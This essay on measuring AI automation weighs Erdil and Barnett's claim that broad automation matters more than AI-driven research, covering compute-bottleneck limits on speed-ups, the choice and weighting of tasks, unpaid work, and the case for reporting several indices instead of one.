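In their Epoch AI article on broad automation, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett challenge the idea that AI will change the economy mainly through research. They credit R&D with about 0.4 percentage points a year of US productivity growth since 1988, only about a fifth of the roughly 1.9% annual growth in output per hour. Investment in buildings and equipment accounts for around half of the growth, and much of the rest comes from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

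*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* estimates that a 1% increase in labor raises output about five times as much as a 1% increase in R&D. Even if R&D accounted for all the growth that investment can't explain, the effect of labor would still be about twice as large. Replying to comments on the piece, Barnett said that "value" in its argument means how much output rises when one input increases.

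By that definition they are probably right, and an investor estimating AI revenue should mostly ignore research tasks. But AI used in a small part of the economy can still do a lot of damage. Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that we should care about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come years before growth speeds up. For example, an AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might find it well worth the money.

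Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. The analogy is loose, and Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return could also come after growth accelerates. Still, the example shows that power can shift enormously while world output stays on its old trend.

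The difference between value and risk answers only part of Erdil and Barnett's argument. They also expect limited computing power for experiments to hold back automated AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion.

How strong it is depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power. Suppose the two start with equal shares of research costs, labor becomes unlimited and computing power stays fixed. For an elasticity σ below one, the most that research output can rise is:

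maximum speed-up = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

Erdil and Barnett mention an elasticity of 0.7, from US manufacturing, which limits the speed-up to a factor of about 5. An elasticity of 0.5 gives a limit of 2, and 0.9 gives 512. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, so the objection could be decisive or nearly irrelevant. Even a fivefold speed-up, if it lasted a year, would give regulators five years of software progress to deal with in one.

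Other researchers expect a larger speed-up. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give about a 60% chance that better software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten. Chan and colleagues calculate that, after full automation, the pace could rise tenfold within about 18 months, so that a year of today's progress would take about five weeks. Their calculation assumes that no other bottleneck appears, which Erdil and Barnett dispute.

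Erdil and Barnett's remaining argument is that research jobs are hard to automate. Of O\*NET's 14 tasks for medical scientists, they judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone (43%, or 40% if the tasks are weighted by their importance scores). The rest include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Erdil and Barnett also had GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work requires physical presence or complicated computer use.

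This is convincing for medicine but much less so for AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers. Chan and colleagues add that AI research has many clear measures of success, and that AI companies have unmatched data on their own work and a strong commercial reason to automate it.

Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI would visibly displace workers on a large scale before it could fully take over R&D. So far, the automation of AI research seems to be ahead. Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research by August 2026, and that autumn economists still disagreed about whether AI had affected employment at all. The prediction could still come true, because no company has fully automated its research, but it looks weaker than it did in 2025.

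Their case is better on what happens after AI research is automated. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving scores on AI research benchmarks, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. AI could improve very quickly at narrow abilities without improving much at broad ones. Some of the experts at CSET's workshop expected this, because AI companies have plenty of data about AI research and little about how other industries work. If they are right, a forecast of when AI research will be automated is a poor guide to when nurses or lawyers will lose work. The forecast would still matter to anyone worried about whether people can oversee what AI companies build.

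### Picking the tasks and measuring them

Forecasters can get the answer they want by choosing which tasks to count. Suppose a list has ten research tasks and AI can do eight of them. Dropping the other two raises the automated share from 80% to 100%, while adding five tasks that AI can't do to the original ten lowers it to 53%. Wage weights are harder to manipulate because they come from payroll data collected for other purposes.

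This is a serious objection to selected sets, but weighting tasks by wages doesn't help if the risk comes from research, which makes up very little of total wages. A better safeguard is to publish the list before rating any AI system, explain how each task contributes to the harm, and let skeptics add tasks. Readers should know if a few reasonable additions move the forecast date by ten years.

Measurement is the harder problem because wage data is public, while the best evidence about AI research is inside a few companies. According to Chan and colleagues, existing mandatory reporting rules either don't properly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report.

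In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures and say no single one is enough. Test results are easy to get, but they may not show how far away automation is. Recording how researchers spend their time would show what people still have to do, but companies would need tracking software and have to deal with privacy concerns. The share of research spending that goes to computing is much simpler to calculate. Since companies may treat such figures as trade secrets, the paper suggests confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals.

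Even good access might not give much warning. CSET describes a ladder of research skills that runs from engineering through experiments and new ideas to setting the direction of research. Evidence about the top of the ladder may appear only shortly before full automation. CSET suggests watching how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs, which is sensible but assumes that the higher rungs aren't much further apart.

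### Work that wages miss

Wage weights give unpaid work a weight of zero. Childcare therefore counts if two parents pay each other to look after each other's children, but not if they each look after their own, even though the amount of childcare is the same.

Weighting tasks by wages could hide a large effect of AI on daily life. Suppose an adult does 30 hours of paid work a week and 25 hours of housework and care, and household robots take over half of the unpaid work. The robots have automated 23% of that person's work, but a wage-weighted measure would show no automation. Weighting by hours fixes this only if it includes unpaid hours, and O\*NET covers occupations rather than households.

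Weighting tasks by wages gives low-paid work some weight, but often too little for the question being asked. If a hospital pays a surgeon $150 an hour and a cleaner $15, an hour of surgery counts as much as ten hours of cleaning. But the surgeon can't safely operate in a dirty room, so the hospital can't run without people until cleaning is automated too, however little the cleaner earns.

Wages are also a poor measure of hardship. Wage weights count the loss of a $300,000 job ten times as much as the loss of a $30,000 job, even though the higher earner probably has savings and the lower earner's household may lose all its income. A government planning unemployment support should count workers, and perhaps also the share of household income that each would lose. Wage weights still suit estimates of lost pay or the market for AI, which are amounts of money.

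### One index or several

A single index, though convenient, would have to combine harms that may arrive decades apart. Suppose AI could do 10% of work by hours, 12% by wages and 90% of AI research, but scored zero on readiness to run an economy alone. The average of the four scores is 28%, which would be too alarming for a labor ministry and far too reassuring for someone watching AI labs.

Different weights wouldn't solve the problem either. The readiness of a chain rises only when AI improves at the weakest task, but any average that gives every task some weight rises even if AI improves only at one of the others.

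Reporting workers, hours and wages together takes little extra work, because all three can use the same ratings of what AI can do. The other measures need their own evidence, some of which takes a lot of work to collect. The biology trial scheduled 39 four-hour sessions for each of 153 people, or nearly 24,000 hours in total, to study AI at one point in its progress. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks and covered only one company. Repeating such work for every new model would be impractical, so these figures will often be older than those based on tests.

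Publishing several numbers also makes it easier to quote only the convenient one. An AI company could tell investors what share of research tasks its systems could do, and give regulators the much smaller share of working hours. Clearer labels would help a little, because "AI could do 12% of paid work, weighted by wages" is harder to misuse than "AI could do 12% of tasks".
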